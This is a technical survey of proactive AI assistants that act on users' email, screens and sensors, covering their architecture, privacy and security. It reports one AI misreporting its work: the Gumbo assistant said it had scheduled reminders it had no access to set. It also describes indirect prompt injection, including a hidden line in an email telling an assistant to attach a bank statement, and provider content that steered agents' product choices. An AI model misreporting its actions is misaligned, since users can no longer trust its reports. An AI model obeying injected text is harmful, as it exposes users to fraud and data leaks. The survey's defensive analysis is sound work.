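# Proactive AI assistants that act on ambient user data: architecture and security

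## What a proactive assistant does between observing and acting

A proactive assistant is an AI system that decides when to help, without needing a request each time. It observes a user's messages, calendar, screen or surroundings, then suggests an action or, if it has permission, carries one out. Current products use large language models, which can read documents, write replies and operate other software. An assistant's ambient input is the data it observes continuously or in the background. Most of the security problems of proactive assistants arise because people other than the user write much of this input. For example, an assistant that acts on an email may be carrying out the sender's wishes.

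Chatbots, request-driven agents and fixed automation rules are older kinds of software that each do part of this work. Shivam explains in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* that a chatbot mainly generates responses within a conversation, whereas an agent plans the steps towards a goal and uses connected services to complete them. In Shivam's example, an agent asked to prepare a business trip could check the flight confirmations, find gaps in the calendar, research transport and draw up a schedule. Such an agent is request-driven because a user starts it and gives it its purpose, even though it may then take many steps alone. A fixed automation rule, such as a mail filter that files every message from one address, runs without a request, but its author chose both the trigger and the response beforehand.

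*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names two properties that distinguish a proactive assistant from a reactive system. The assistant has some discretion over when to help, and the help it gives can depend on preferences, constraints or history that the user has not restated.

Scheduled tasks are a borderline case. ChatGPT Pulse, a feature for subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan, did overnight research on topics it picked from past chats, memory and feedback, and presented the results in the morning. OpenAI announces the feature's retirement in its help page *ChatGPT Pulse* and advises users to ask for a scheduled daily briefing instead. The two outputs may look alike, but the user chooses when a scheduled briefing runs and what it covers, and can judge the result against that request. Exposure to outsiders hardly changes, because a scheduled briefing that covers email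 still reads text written by strangers.

Most products on sale in December 2026 combine delegated work with some unrequested help. OpenAI's dots fit the definition most closely. OpenAI launched them in September for Pro subscribers and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, as Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot may detect an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or find that a television the user recently bought has become cheaper and start a refund request once the user approves. Meta's Muse went on sale in the United States in September. By 12 November it was also available in Canada, Japan and Singapore, as Kumari notes in *Meta's personal AI assistant Muse arrives on Apple, Android smartwatches*, and it reached the United Kingdom later that month. Muse mainly does delegated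 work, pursuing a goal the user states across apps and websites. It also makes unprompted suggestions, which users can reduce or switch off, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026). Google's Gemini Spark is now called Tasks in Gemini and has been free in six countries since 17 November, as Clubic reports in *L'agent IA de Gemini peut désormais appeler le garagiste et prendre rendez-vous*. Its work is delegated or scheduled, because the user assigns each task or sets up a routine, such as a morning review of email and calendar. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which handles files and connected applications, also supports scheduled workflows.

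### The dinner message

Suppose an assistant has access to a user's email, calendar, screen and payments. Someone emails the user that Thursday's dinner has moved and that the deposit should go to a new account. The assistant can form three candidate actions: updating the calendar, replying to the sender, or paying the deposit. A candidate action is a specific action, with its parameters, that the assistant has formed but not yet carried out.

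The harm from a mistake depends on the action. The user can restore a calendar entry in seconds. From a reply, the sender learns that the address is active and the dinner is real, and may also learn who is coming. Money transferred to a stranger's account may be impossible to recover.

The email may well be genuine, because restaurants do move bookings and change banks, but it may also come from a fraudster who has learned of the dinner. The wording could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the address that sent the original booking or a phone call to the restaurant. Ignoring every such message would avoid the fraud, but the assistant would also miss changes of plan that the user wants it to notice.

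### The stages

Some assistants perform several of the following steps in a single call to the model. This section describes the steps separately because hostile text can enter at some of them and a check can stop it at others.

1. Capture: software collects the ambient input, which may be a new email, a notification, an image of the screen, sound or a location.
2. Filtering: the system discards, shortens or masks part of the input before further processing. Muse, for example, ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected mailbox, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). A filter might drop a newsletter and keep the dinner email.
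3. Wake decision: the system decides that the current observations justify further processing or an intervention. Most observations should end here. Errors at this stage or before it produce messages that nobody wanted. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* relays a Reuters report that one Meta employee received a Muse message containing random bank balances; a bug that Meta has since fixed apparently accounts for most of the problems in that report.
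4. Context retrieval: the system fetches what it needs to interpret the observation, here the calendar entry for Thursday, earlier correspondence about the booking and any saved preferences.
5. Candidate action: the model forms particular actions and fills in their parameters. For the payment these are an amount, a recipient and an account number, and the account number comes straight from the email.
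6. Permission check: software compares the candidate action with what the user has allowed. The user may have given a standing permission, which is a permission granted once that covers later actions of a stated kind, such as editing calendar entries. The check protects the user only if it is an enforcement point, a component that can block an operation and that the model cannot override. A sentence in the model's instructions asking it to be careful with money is no such component.
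7. Approval: a person decides to let a particular candidate action or plan go ahead. The basis for that decision is the proposal, meaning what the assistant shows the user about the candidate action, including the reason for it.
8. Execution: the system calls the calendar, mail or payment service. From this point the chance of undoing the action depends on that service.
9. Memory: the system stores some of what it has seen and done. It might record the new account number as the restaurant's. If the record lacks provenance, that is, where the information came from and who could have written it, a later payment may go to the same account without anyone looking at the email again.

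An event doesn't have to pass through every stage. With a standing permission, the calendar change can go directly from the permission check to execution. Later retrieval draws on what the system stored in memory.

### A compact notation

Wang and colleagues describe the middle of this sequence, from the observation to the proposal, in three formulas:

$$w_t = W(o_t, H_t)$$

$$\tilde{Z}_{u,t} = R(o_t, H_t, Z_u)$$

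$$P_t = \pi(o_t, H_t, \tilde{Z}_{u,t})$$

The subscript $t$ marks the moment and $u$ the user. The symbol $o_t$ stands for the current observation of the environment, $H_t$ for the history of the interaction, and $Z_u$ for the user context that the agent can reach with its ordinary permissions. The function $W$ takes the observation and the history and returns the wake decision $w_t$. The function $R$ selects from $Z_u$ the part that matters for the task, and the tilde on $\tilde{Z}_{u,t}$ marks this smaller selection. The agent itself is $\pi$. When help seems appropriate, it constructs the proposal $P_t$, which has three parts:

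$$P_t = (c_t, r_t, s_t)$$

$c_t$ is what the agent puts forward, $r_t$ is the rationale that relates it to the user, and $s_t$ is optional prospective support, an offer of further help. In the dinner case, $o_t$ contains the new email, $H_t$ the earlier exchanges between user and assistant about the evening, and $Z_u$ the mailbox, calendar and saved preferences. The agent could propose paying the deposit to the new account ($c_t$) because the restaurant has moved the booking and the deposit is due ($r_t$), and offer to tell the other guests ($s_t$).

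All three functions take the observation $o_t$ as input. An attacker who writes part of it can therefore influence whether the assistant wakes, which private information it looks up and what it proposes. The rationale $r_t$ depends on the same observation as the action $c_t$, so a user who reads the rationale to check the action may be reading the attacker's account of events.

$W$ and $R$ are conceptual operators, and a real system need not have a separate module for either. Wang and colleagues ran their tests in three research environments that show the range of designs. TGL calls the language model for assistance only when an explicit trigger fires. ProPerSim emphasizes retrieving user information from earlier interactions. In PARE, the assistant follows the changing state of several applications while a simulated user works in them. The notation stops at the proposal and has no symbols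 for permission checks, execution or writing to memory. Its $c_t$ is also less specific than a candidate action, since it can be a recommendation that omits details a payment would require, such as an account number.

### The threat model

A threat model states who might attack a system, what they can do, what they want, and which parts the defender relies on.

Many people can write to the data that a proactive assistant observes. Anyone who knows the user's email address can put text in the inbox, and an invitation can put text in the calendar. A website's author controls what appears on the screen when the user visits it, and outside companies write much of the data that the assistant's tools return. Wang and colleagues describe this as a mismatch of authority. The author of a web page has the right to decide what is on the page, but not what a visitor's agent does.

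The attacker may want money, such as the payment in the dinner case. A reply could also reveal private information or commit the user to something, and a false entry in memory could help a later attack. Some attackers only want to sell something. Wang and colleagues study a provider who controls only the content about its own product and cannot see the user's data or change the agent's instructions, tools or permissions. The provider writes generic directions, and the agent, which has access to the user's data, adds personal reasons for choosing the product. With GPT-5 as the assistant in PARE, simulated users authorised the provider's product in 9.5% of episodes when the content was neutral and in 86.9% under the full attack, averaged over six user models. The increase was smaller in the other two environments, at 47.0 percentage points in TGL and 33.7 in ProPerSim. These results show that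 write access to a product description can be enough to change the final decision, but no real people took part, so how often they would authorise the product remains unknown.

The trusted parts are the user's and developer's instructions, the permission settings, the enforcement points and the screen where the user gives approval. Stolen devices and dishonest developers are separate problems. The model is partly trusted. Nobody has tampered with it, but once it has read outside text, the defender can no longer assume that its output serves the user.

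That caution is needed because of indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places text in content the assistant reads and the model follows it as an instruction. This differs from direct injection, where the person using the system supplies the hostile instruction. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as text in the same context, and it can mistake one for the other. For example, the dinner email might contain a line, invisible to the user, that directs the assistant to attach a recent bank statement to its reply.

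An email can also do harm without containing instructions to the assistant. The sender can write to the user in ordinary language and make a false claim about an account. An assistant that treats the claim as fact will decide on its own to make a payment, and a filter that searches for commands to the model will miss the email. Defences have to deal with false information as well as injected instructions.

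Proactivity makes both attacks easier to start. Hostile text can't affect a request-driven agent until the user gives it a task that leads it to the text. A proactive assistant reads new mail as it arrives, so the attacker only has to send the message and get past the wake decision.

Least privilege is the principle that a component should have only the permissions its task requires, and only while it needs them. This limits the damage if something else fails. Meta, for instance, lets users allow Muse to read their email but not send it. If the assistant in the dinner case can edit the calendar but cannot pay, a fraudulent message may disrupt Thursday evening's plans but cannot cost the user the deposit.

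The principle is harder to apply to a proactive assistant than to a request-driven agent, whose permissions the user can fit to the requested task. A proactive assistant must read user data before any task exists and cannot predict which message will matter, so it almost unavoidably needs broad read access. Its power to send, pay or delete can stay narrow until a candidate action needs it. OpenAI appears to separate permissions this way for dots. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) describes their activity between conversations as read-only. Read access is still risky, because an assistant that has read a bank statement can repeat its contents in the next reply it has permission to send.

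## Ambient input: what is collected, filtered and kept

A proactive assistant has to read widely before it has a task, and how much it learns depends on the source. A calendar connection gives it the user's appointments, while screenshots capture whatever the user opens, including the calendar. Sources also differ in which other people they record and how easily an outsider can insert content into them.

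| Source | What it reveals | Who else appears in it | Who can write into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App connectors (authorised links to a mailbox, calendar or other service) | The content and history of that service, usually with senders and dates | Correspondents, guests, people they mention | Anyone who can email or invite the user |
| Notifications | Short extracts from many apps, including apps without a connector | Senders and members of group chats | Contacts, shops, any app that sends alerts |
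| Screenshots | Whatever is open, including private chats and account pages | Everyone in an open chat, photo or video call | The author of any page, advertisement or message on display |
| Microphone | Speech and background sound | Everyone within earshot | Anyone speaking nearby, and any loudspeaker |
| Camera | Surroundings, objects, visible text | Everyone in view | Anyone who can put up a sign or a screen |
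| Location | Places visited, routines, home and workplace | Companions and family, indirectly | Few outsiders, though the map data that gives coordinates a meaning comes from others |

The dinner email can reach the assistant by several of these routes, each providing different evidence of who sent it. A mail connector provides the sender's address, which the assistant can compare with the address that sent the original booking. A notification may contain only a display name and the first line. With a screenshot, the model has to read the sender's name from an image, and that name is whatever the sender chose.

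Some sources also leave copies where the user may not expect them. Schneier on Security, in *Entries Tagged "Signal"*, cites a 404 Media report that the FBI recovered Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone after the encrypted messaging app had been deleted. The phone had kept copies in its notification database. The FBI needed the phone and forensic software to get them, but an assistant with permission to read notifications receives the same text in normal operation.

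Combining data sources reveals more about a person than any one source does. The campaign group Privacy International gives an example in *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust*. A music service may record that someone is playing a playlist called "depressing songs", but an assistant can compare this with the person's recent messages and infer how they feel and why.

### Sensing on demand

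Running a smart-glasses camera at a high rate all day would drain the battery. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses low-power sensors to determine when to raise the camera's sampling rate. Its prototype consists of smart glasses, a phone and a server, and it offers help such as bus times or price comparisons as the wearer goes about the day.

1. Motion, location and sound sensors run continuously. The system looks up which places are near the wearer, detects conversations and transcribes them.
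2. By default the camera takes an image every 60 seconds. When the wearer is moving, or is near a place such as a shop, station, restaurant or museum, the interval drops to 5 seconds.
3. Each image goes to a vision-language model, which can process pictures and text together. The model also receives the other sensor data and the wearer's stated preferences, and it judges whether the wearer needs help at that moment.
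4. If the model sees a need, the camera stays at the faster rate. Otherwise it returns to the slower one. Once a cue has raised the rate, the system ignores that cue for 20 seconds, so that a long walk doesn't keep overriding the model.
5. Before showing anything, the system checks that the wearer's view has stayed steady, a sign of real interest, and that the message does not repeat a recent one.

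The model's judgement in the third step is a wake decision that also controls how much the system captures next, so capture and waking form a loop.

To test ProAgent, 20 volunteers recorded 92 hours of daily life in five cities and then marked the periods in which they would have accepted help. ProAgent's timing was up to 27.7% more accurate than that of five comparison systems. Its rate of false detections, meaning help that nobody needed, was up to 20.5% lower, and it missed up to 9.2% fewer opportunities. It ran its camera and model 0.86 times as often as the best comparison system. Compared with idling, hourly battery use rose by 4.2% on the phone and 12.1% on one model of glasses, and the prototype still needed external batteries for long sessions. In a questionnaire, 85% of the volunteers said they would use ProAgent daily. They were students and researchers with a mean age of 24, and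 they rated help that ProAgent had generated from captured sensor data, so the figure is weak evidence of how people would feel after wearing it for months.

Yang and colleagues also removed each of the two camera controls separately. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 3.1% without the lightweight cues and by 21.2% without the model's control over the camera. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the component that interprets the scene, and other people can change what the scene contains. A poster that caused the model to predict a need could keep the camera at its faster rate. The tests included no such attack, but some of the comparison systems offered help in response to subway advertisements while the participant was looking at a phone.

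### Sampling, duplicates and redaction

Sampling reduces what a system collects, but engineers usually choose the rate to save power. ProAgent takes 60 images an hour at its slower setting and 720 at its faster one. It switches to the faster setting near shops, stations and restaurants, where the camera will also capture the most strangers. A schedule designed to protect bystanders might take fewer images in those places.

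Removing duplicates also reduces the volume. Reducto, an older method that Yang and colleagues used in two of the comparison systems, discards video frames that differ little from the frames before them. ProAgent applies a similar idea to its own messages. When the researchers switched off the two checks in the fifth step, the number of displayed reminders nearly doubled and false detections rose by 5.3%, with almost no change in the F1 score. Any similarity filter can discard a small difference that matters. After "The deposit is due on Thursday", a filter could drop "The deposit is due on Thursday, to a different account" as a repeat because the two are close in wording and meaning.

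Redaction removes or masks particular items, such as passwords and card numbers. It works best on text with a recognisable form, like the one-time codes that Muse ignores. A friend's remark about an illness is harder to redact because it has no such form, and whether it is private depends on who is telling whom.

### Contextual integrity and the Audit module

Contextual integrity, a theory from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, is the principle that information should flow only in ways allowed by the norms of the setting where someone shared it. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to discuss it with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. The information is the same in both cases, and telling the employer is improper only because of who receives it.

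Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, turned this principle into a filter. Their General User Model, or GUM, observes what someone does on a computer and writes short statements about that person. One component captures the screen when the user types or clicks, and a vision-language model transcribes the result. Another collects notifications. The Audit module then examines each update before GUM draws conclusions from it. It retrieves what GUM has already inferred about the user's habits, and a language model answers five questions:

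- Is the user disclosing any new information?
- What type of data is it?
- Who is its primary subject?
- Who is the recipient?
- Should the data go to the model?

In the researchers' example, a professor types a banking password. GUM has recorded him sharing course materials with colleagues but never login details, and has inferred that he discusses money only with his spouse, so the module blocks the update.

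By then, the vision-language model has already transcribed the screen. The module limits only what GUM keeps and infers, so a user who doesn't want software to read the password at all needs to block the screen capture itself. The module also derives its norms from the user's behaviour, so those norms reflect the expectations of the user's correspondents only as far as the user has respected them.

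For the evaluation, 18 people each fed their last 200 emails into a GUM and reviewed a sample of its statements. They flagged 7 of 180, or 3.9%, as violating their privacy preferences. None of the statements repeated a card number, phone number or address. Participants rated the system's account of their sharing habits at 6.06 out of 7 on average. Shaikh and colleagues nevertheless call the seven a non-negligible number. One participant, who flagged two statements, was surprised to see friends named. Another, who flagged three, found that the GUM had inferred their interests from a phishing email.

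The low rate doesn't measure how well the Audit module works, because the researchers didn't compare GUM with a version that lacked it. Some or most of the remaining 173 statements might have been acceptable anyway. The rate also doesn't measure how much useful material the module threw away.

A second study put Gumbo, an assistant built on GUM, on five people's computers for five days. One participant had viewed and discussed sensitive topics with other people, and the module mistakenly inferred that it could save them. Talking to a friend about something is a poor reason to let software record it, and contextual integrity is meant to distinguish those two flows of information. The participant wanted the module to apply stricter standards than the user's behaviour implied, and to be able to audit the module itself.

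### People recorded without being users

The friends named in GUM's statements had not installed anything. The evaluation counted them only because the owner of the inbox objected, and a different owner might not have. Other people's data can also make the assistant useful. The participant who complained about sensitive topics also praised a moving plan in which Gumbo had worked out the budget, the destination and the identity of a roommate. Much of that detail came from the participant's conversation with the roommate.

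*Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri*, from It's FOSS, explains that an assistant on any one device can expose everyone in a group chat, because the conversation appears on every participant's screen. No participant can prevent this by changing only their own settings.

Anyone who receives a message can already take a screenshot and store it online, so Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* describes the risk of a plug-in that gives ChatGPT access to a user's messages as one of human trust more than technology. But someone who takes a screenshot chooses a message and knows what they are doing, whereas continuous capture saves messages without that choice, and people can stop noticing it. Two of Gumbo's five participants said they sometimes forgot that it was running.

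Yang and colleagues suggest using lights or sounds to alert bystanders when cameras or microphones are active. Even with this notice, a stranger on a train can refuse only by moving away.

### Where the processing happens

An assistant can analyse ambient input on the user's device, in an ordinary cloud, or in a cloud with hardware protection. In an ordinary cloud, the provider's servers decrypt the data to process it, and the provider sets the rules for who may see it. A cloud with hardware protection, often called confidential computing, keeps the data in memory that the processor isolates from the provider's staff and other software. Before sending anything, the user's device can also check cryptographic evidence of which program is running there.

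| Threat | On the device | Ordinary cloud | Hardware-protected cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider reads or reuses the data | Removed for data that stays there | Remains, subject to the provider's policy | Much reduced, if the isolation holds and covers all processing |
| A government demands the data from the provider | Provider has nothing to hand over | Remains | Reduced, if the service stores nothing readable |
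| Someone steals or infects the device | Remains, and a local archive raises the stakes | Remains for data and accounts on the device | Same as for an ordinary cloud |
| Hostile or false content in the input | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Systems described as running "on the device" often run only partly there. Yang and colleagues say that ProAgent can run on the user's hardware, such as a laptop, without cloud access, but the version they tested uses Google's services to look up places near a set of coordinates. Shaikh and colleagues intend GUM to run locally one day, but used their own servers in the studies because the models needed data-centre chips. Vendors can also withdraw a local option. Privacy International points out that Amazon, citing the demands of generative AI features, stopped letting Echo owners prevent their speakers from sending it data.

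Splitting the work between a local model and the cloud is technically plausible. When Yang and colleagues moved ProAgent from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 32-billion-parameter one, its accuracy in deciding whether to help rose by only 1.1%, compared with 3.1% for its choice of tools. A small local model might therefore discard most observations and leave the cloud to handle the few that lead to an action. Any message that passes the local model would still leave the device.

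According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats*, Signal considers confidential computing insufficient because AI providers would still decide how much privacy users get. The hardware can show which program is running, but the provider writes the program and can change it.

### Recall and Proactive Assistance

Microsoft's Recall shows that local processing can leave serious privacy and security problems unsolved. Recall, which is more a search tool than a proactive assistant, takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can later find something they have seen. At its launch in May 2024, Microsoft promised that the screenshots would stay on the PC. According to Privacy International, security analysts then found that the system did not redact sensitive data and that its database held text from everything the user had viewed, including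 emails and messages the user had since deleted. Anyone who got into the computer could find all of this in one place.

Microsoft redesigned Recall that year, making it optional and off by default. Windows now encrypts the screenshots with keys protected by a security chip, isolates Recall's processing from the rest of the system, and requires the user to sign in before searching. Users can exclude apps and websites, and a filter is meant to leave out passwords, identity documents and card numbers, though Privacy International notes mixed results in tests. These changes make it much harder for malware or another user of the PC to copy the archive, but they do less to protect the people whose messages are in it. Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots on Windows 11 in 2025, warning that the database could keep even disappearing messages indefinitely.

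Google has described a similar local design for a feature that does make unrequested suggestions. Android Authority's *Here's your first look at Google's upcoming 'Proactive Assistance' feature for Gemini* reports that its journalists found the unreleased feature in Google's Android app in April 2026 and switched it on. The feature uses data from the screen, notifications and apps the user selects. According to the description in the app, all processing happens on the device in an encrypted environment, and Google uses none of the data for training or human review. Google had not announced a release date, and it is unclear whether the feature has since shipped under that name. In November, *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) referred to Google's new agentic features for Android as Gemini Intelligence.

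### Assistants inside the operating system

Phones isolate apps from one another, so a messaging app can keep its contents from other apps. The operating system runs beneath all of them, so an assistant built into it can read an app's screen without the app's cooperation. End-to-end encryption makes messages readable only on the devices of the people in the conversation, but it doesn't stop the assistant from reading them there, because the app has to decrypt a message to display it.

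Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, raised this objection in a March 2025 talk, which TechRadar covered in *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*. She argued that an agent asked to book a concert for a group of friends would need access to the user's browser, card details, calendar and messages, with something like unrestricted control of the system. By that November, she was calling AI agents an “existential threat” to secure messaging, as Nolan (2025) reports in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*.

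On 20 November 2026, Signal announced that it was extending its screenshot blocking from Windows to phones. On iPhones with iOS 27, a setting called "Block Siri AI" prevents screenshots and screen recordings by default. On Android, the app turns on a similar protection when it detects an assistant trying to read its screen, but It's FOSS notes that the app can't reliably detect this on some phones. Signal has found no dependable method for Macs. Files on the device also remain readable when screenshots are blocked. Infosecurity Magazine reports Signal's claim that Meta's Muse, a third-party agent, reaches app data through accessibility settings, which let assistive tools read and control the screen. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Klosowski (2026) calls the new default a useful barrier.

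Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a documented way to exclude their apps from AI access. Privacy International wants assistants to keep their access minimal and brief, offer no button that accepts everything at once, provide logs that let users check what the assistant has read, and process data locally wherever possible.

Politico covered the dispute in November 2026. According to Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane*, Signal's head of strategy, Udbhav Tiwari, said that billions of devices that could permanently spy on their users would make Edward Snowden's disclosures about American mass surveillance look like a joke. Governments could demand the data the agents had collected, he argued, without breaking encryption or installing malware. Apple, Google and Microsoft declined to comment. Meta told Politico that Muse was private, safe and secure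 by design and that it was working constructively with regulators, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Știrile ProTV's *Telefoanele ar putea deveni instrumente de spionaj prin inteligență artificială* adds that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the British data protection regulator. Signal says it is in talks with Apple and Google and is "cautiously optimistic" about some of the companies.

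Tiwari's comparison concerns what the devices could do. How much a government could obtain depends on whether the assistant stores what it reads and whether the data leaves the phone, so a design like Google's would remove much of the danger if it works as described. The objection about control is harder to answer. Apple has added a list of apps that Siri AI may not read, but each user sets only their own list, so one participant in a chat cannot stop the others' assistants from reading it. A developer's opt-out would protect everyone by default, but it would make the assistant less useful to people who want its help. For example, someone whose friends arrange dinners on Signal might like the assistant to notice when a dinner has been moved.

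### Privacy filtering and security filtering

A privacy filter controls whether information may reach the assistant, but it cannot replace a security filter, which controls how far the assistant may rely on that information. The dinner email, for example, passes a privacy filter whether it comes from the restaurant or from a fraudster. It contains no password or card number. It does contain an account number, but the sender supplied that for the user to pay into, and a filter that masked all such numbers would also make genuine invoices useless. The Audit module's questions would give no reason to block the email either, since the user is disclosing nothing and people expect a mail assistant to read messages about their bookings.

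The phishing email in the GUM study passed in the same way. The participant flagged the resulting statements as privacy violations, but the underlying fault was that GUM had accepted an attacker's text as true, with fairly high confidence. Shaikh and colleagues warn that attackers could write such messages deliberately. They suggest asking the user to confirm information that seems out of character, or screening for crafted content as spam filters do. A later section examines related detectors of injected text. A security filter has the opposite gap, because it would let through a friend's honest email about her illness even though she may not want an assistant to keep it.

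The two filters can also conflict. A privacy filter may remove names and addresses because they identify people, but they are also evidence of who sent a message. If the filter strips the sender's address from the dinner email and keeps the text, the assistant has a new account number but cannot check the sender against the booking. The system can avoid this by comparing the address with the one on the original booking and attaching the result to the message before it discards the address.

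## Candidate actions: how observations become proposals

Once the dinner email has passed the filters, the assistant has to work out what it means for the user and whether to act on it. GUM, the user model whose Audit module appeared in the previous section, turns observations into statements about the user. The assistant Gumbo then turns those statements into suggestions.

### From observations to statements

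An observation in GUM is a raw record, such as the transcript of a screenshot, along with its source, time and identifier. Three modules process each observation, mostly with a language model (Llama 3.3 70B).

1. Propose. The model writes a rationale that connects the observation to the user, then a statement, then a confidence from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. In an example from Shaikh and colleagues, an invitation on the screen supports the statement that a friend has invited the user to a wedding, with a confidence of 1.0. That the user needs to buy or rent a suit is a guess, and gets 0.4.
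2. Retrieve. The software searches GUM's existing statements for any that relate to the new one.
3. Revise. The model reads the new statement, the related older ones and the observations behind them. It then rewrites the statement and gives it a new confidence.

Retrieval starts with a keyword search that gives each stored statement $i$ a relevance score $r_i$. The software lowers this score as the statement ages:

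$$\tilde{r}_i = r_i \, e^{-2\alpha_i a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the age in days and $\alpha_i$ is a decay score that the model chose for that statement, since "the user is eating ice cream" goes out of date sooner than "the user is a PhD student". The software then selects statements one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

$$0.5\,\tilde{r}_i - 0.5\,\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the statement's similarity to the closest one already selected. Subtracting it keeps near copies from filling the results. Finally, a language model labels each result as identical, similar or unrelated to the new statement.

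None of these scores depends on who wrote the underlying text. If a fraudulent message mentions the restaurant and evening of a real booking, GUM is more likely to retrieve that booking and place it beside the message.

Revising a statement can sharply change its confidence score. GUM had inferred, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, that the paper's first author looked at ice cream recipes while writing. A second statement, also at 6, recorded that he had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model merged the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the confidence to 10. Contradictory evidence can lower the score. A statement whose score falls to zero stays in the store, but searches omit it by default.

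### How accurate the statements are

In the email study, each of the 18 participants judged 30 statements, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. On average, participants found 76.15% of the full system's statements accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. The figure was 73.28% without retrieval and 74.41% without retrieval or revision, so these modules made no significant difference to accuracy.

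They did improve the confidence scores, which the researchers measured with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 without retrieval, and most of its remaining error came from confidence scores that were too low. The result is modest, because giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18.

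The study also provides little evidence about hostile input. Shaikh and colleagues asked participants to skip any statement that violated their privacy preferences, and these included a false statement that GUM drew from a phishing email. The accuracy figures therefore presumably exclude the clearest case of deception in the data. Shaikh and colleagues also acknowledge that a handful of GUM's statements are confident but wrong.

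### From statements to suggestions

When GUM produces a new statement, Gumbo retrieves related statements and their observations. The model then generates five suggestions and estimates the probability that the user would find each one valuable. A filter removes suggestions that repeat the wording of earlier ones, and Gumbo decides which of the rest to show using the rule described below.

Gumbo also carries out part of a suggestion before the user sees it, if doing so has no irreversible effects. For the wedding guest, it could look for places that rent suits, but it should not order a suit. The user can rate or comment on the result, and Gumbo passes this feedback to GUM as another observation.

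In the five-day trial, Gumbo spent the first day only observing. Participants judged 79% of the sampled statements accurate. The Brier score was 0.28, again mainly because Gumbo's confidence was too low. A fixed confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25, which is slightly better.

Participants rated 25% of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant, who had never managed to turn on Gmail notifications, was delighted to receive an unrequested guide to doing so. A further 20.69% of the suggestions were good ideas that were poorly executed. For example, Gumbo reported that it had scheduled reminders for a participant, although it had no access to the notification system. Other suggestions arrived when the person was finishing the task or had already done it. All five participants knew the researchers or one of their acquaintances, so their ratings may have been generous.

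### The threshold for intervening

The rule that selects Gumbo's suggestions dates from Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which set out ways to combine automated services with direct user control. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. His example was LookOut, which Mutlu describes in lecture slides as an email assistant that decided when to help schedule meetings.

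The rule compares expected utilities, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. Course slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, give it as

$$eu(A \mid E) = p(G \mid E)\,u(A,G) + [1 - p(G \mid E)]\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$A$ is the action, $E$ is the evidence, and $G$ is the possibility that the user has the goal the action would serve. A similar equation gives the value of doing nothing, and the system chooses the option with the higher value.

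Gumbo uses a benefit $B$ for help the user wants, a cost $C_{FP}$ for help they don't want, and a cost $C_{FN}$ for staying silent when they did want it. With $p$ as the probability that the user wants the help, intervening pays when

$$pB - (1-p)\,C_{FP} > -p\,C_{FN}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{B + C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

Suppose an assistant gains 5 points for a correct guess, loses 2 for a wrong one and scores 0 for staying silent. Intervening is then better than staying silent, on average, when the probability that the guess is correct is above 2/7, or about 0.29. If a wrong payment loses 500 points, the threshold rises to 500/505, or about 0.99. If, in the first case, the assistant also loses 3 points for missing a chance to help, the threshold falls to 0.2.

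The same email can therefore justify one action and not another. At a probability of 0.95, the assistant should move the dinner in the calendar but not send the deposit. GUM's ten-point scale is too coarse for the deposit decision because it has no value between roughly 0.9 and 1.

Asking the user is a third option. A patent application that Horvitz filed in April 1999 distinguishes an automatic action from a suggested one that needs the user's approval. Suppose that asking about the deposit is worth 4 when the payment is right, because answering takes some effort, and −1 when it is wrong, because the user just declines. Asking is then better than doing nothing if the probability that the payment is right is above 0.2, while paying without asking is better than asking only if that probability is above 0.998. This assumes that the user recognises a wrong payment when asked.

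The formula works only if its estimates are accurate. In Gumbo, a language model estimates the probability, benefit and costs from the same statements, and the calibration figures above cover the statements, not these estimates. Horvitz's rule also treats each intervention as independent, though a tenth suggestion in an hour is more annoying than the first. Too many suggestions still passed the rule, so Shaikh and colleagues added a limit of one per minute.

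### Wake decisions without a language model

An assistant must repeatedly decide whether to wake, even when the answer is almost always to stay silent. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a desktop assistant that checks every 15 seconds by default and processes the activity history each time. Their alternative, temporal graph learning (TGL), uses a small neural network to make these decisions.

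TGL represents the user's activity as a graph. Each event, such as an edit or a page visit, is a node, and so is each file, application, web page or search it involves. Links connect each event to these items and to the events just before and after it. Five edits to one file therefore link to the same file node, whereas a language model reading a log has to infer that five mentions refer to one file. The network combines information from neighbouring nodes in three rounds, then scores whether the current event warrants help and how relevant each item is. If the first score is at least 0.5, TGL calls a language model and passes it the activity history with up to 20 ranked items.

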